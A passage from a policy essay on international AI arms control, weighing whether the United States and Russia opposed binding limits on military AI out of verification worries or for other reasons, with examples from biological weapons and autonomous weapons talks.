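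The administration did little with the idea. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports that the United States submitted no working paper on it to the treaty's December 2025 meetings. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno instead spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could strengthen the treaty and included the question "What exactly is AI?" DiNanno said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he mentioned verification again only in his last paragraph, and did not mention AI there.

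By August 2026 a working group was trying to agree on ways to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. The report does not describe the questions, so they may have been about drafting. But nearly a year after Trump's offer, his government was at least hesitant about making verification compulsory.

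Russia's conduct is also hard to reconcile with its statements. According to Fluegel, it quickly called Trump's proposal "brilliant". It then blocked the agenda of the treaty's annual meeting that December, and did the same at the autonomous weapons conference a year later. CBW Events lists Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions of the working group.

Trump proposed in a speech an international system for inspecting some of the most sensitive research a country does. His government's sovereignty objection to international control may therefore depend on the subject, or on whether the United States would be in charge. Alternatively, he and his advisers may not have thought through what such a system would require of American laboratories, which would explain why so little followed. The proposal does not show that AI limits can be verified, because using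 AI to look for a secret weapons laboratory is a different task from checking whether a government obeys limits on AI.

### What silence about verification shows

No government in the count said it declined a limit on AI because nobody could check whether others complied. This omission can be interpreted in more than one way.

On the first reading, verification and definitions were secondary reasons. The United States voted against a panel that only reports on research and against three days of talks, neither of which could have required inspections or needed an exact definition of AI. A government that refuses even these must have other sufficient reasons. Helberg's remark about supranational bodies supports this reading, because even a perfect inspection system would not meet his objection if such a body ran it. So does Hoxtell's finding that concerns about economic competitiveness and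 national security had overshadowed the early momentum for binding rules.

On the second reading, the talks were at too early a stage for verification to come up, and governments would have raised it as a problem with AI limits as soon as the talks became serious. Delegations seldom criticise the inspection rules of a treaty that has no draft, and the Geneva weapons text had no inspection rules. When American delegates considered a verification protocol in 2001, they criticised its verification. In 2025 they made the same criticism of a proposed treaty on weapons in space.

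Supporters of international rules, including Yoshua Bengio and the Dutch defence minister, had already raised concerns about compliance, so governments that opposed such rules had probably considered the problem too.

The first reading better explains the actual refusals, but its supporters go too far if they conclude that verification would not have stopped an agreement. Either obstacle could be enough to prevent a treaty, and a refusal based on one does not show that the other is absent. If the United States dropped its objection to international bodies, it might still refuse to limit its military AI without a way to check on China.

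The evidence from non-binding texts could also fit the second reading. A government that fears others would cheat on a treaty may resist even harmless talks because it expects them to lead to one. This is possible, but the American and Russian delegations said a good deal about where such talks might lead and did not mention cheating. They had no obvious reason to hide a concern that many people would have found persuasive, unless they wanted to keep inspectors out of their own facilities.

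Some limits would be harder to verify than others. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so inspectors would at least know where to look. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips record occasional snapshots of a model during training, which inspectors could compare with the owner's declarations. A rule that a drone must wait for human approval is much harder to check, because it concerns only software. Governments' silence about both problems is not evidence of whether either can be solved.

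Some experts doubt that governments could reach an agreement. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement against using AI to create biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". An agreement could be unrealistic because governments do not want it or because nobody could enforce it, and Lewis's criticism is compatible with both explanations.

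Better evidence could separate the two.

| Evidence | If verification was secondary | If the talks ended too early for it to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a draft with inspection rules | Governments repeat their objections to the forum, to regulation or to being bound | Governments argue mainly about the inspections |
| Response to a proven way of checking compliance | Positions stay the same | Some reluctant governments start to negotiate |
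| Internal records of past decisions | Officials seldom discussed cheating | Officials discussed it but saw no need to raise it yet |

Internal records would be the best evidence of whether a government meant its stated reasons, but governments usually keep them secret for decades. A government's response to a draft treaty is easier to obtain but less reliable, because a government that wants no treaty can always find fault with the inspectors. A more reliable sign than such a response would be a government naming the inspections it would accept and then accepting them when others offered them. The United States did something similar with its terms on private companies in the Council of Europe talks.

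Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could propose an article on inspections for the instrument due in Geneva by 2028. They may well decide not to, because under the consensus rule it would give Russia and the United States another provision to reject.
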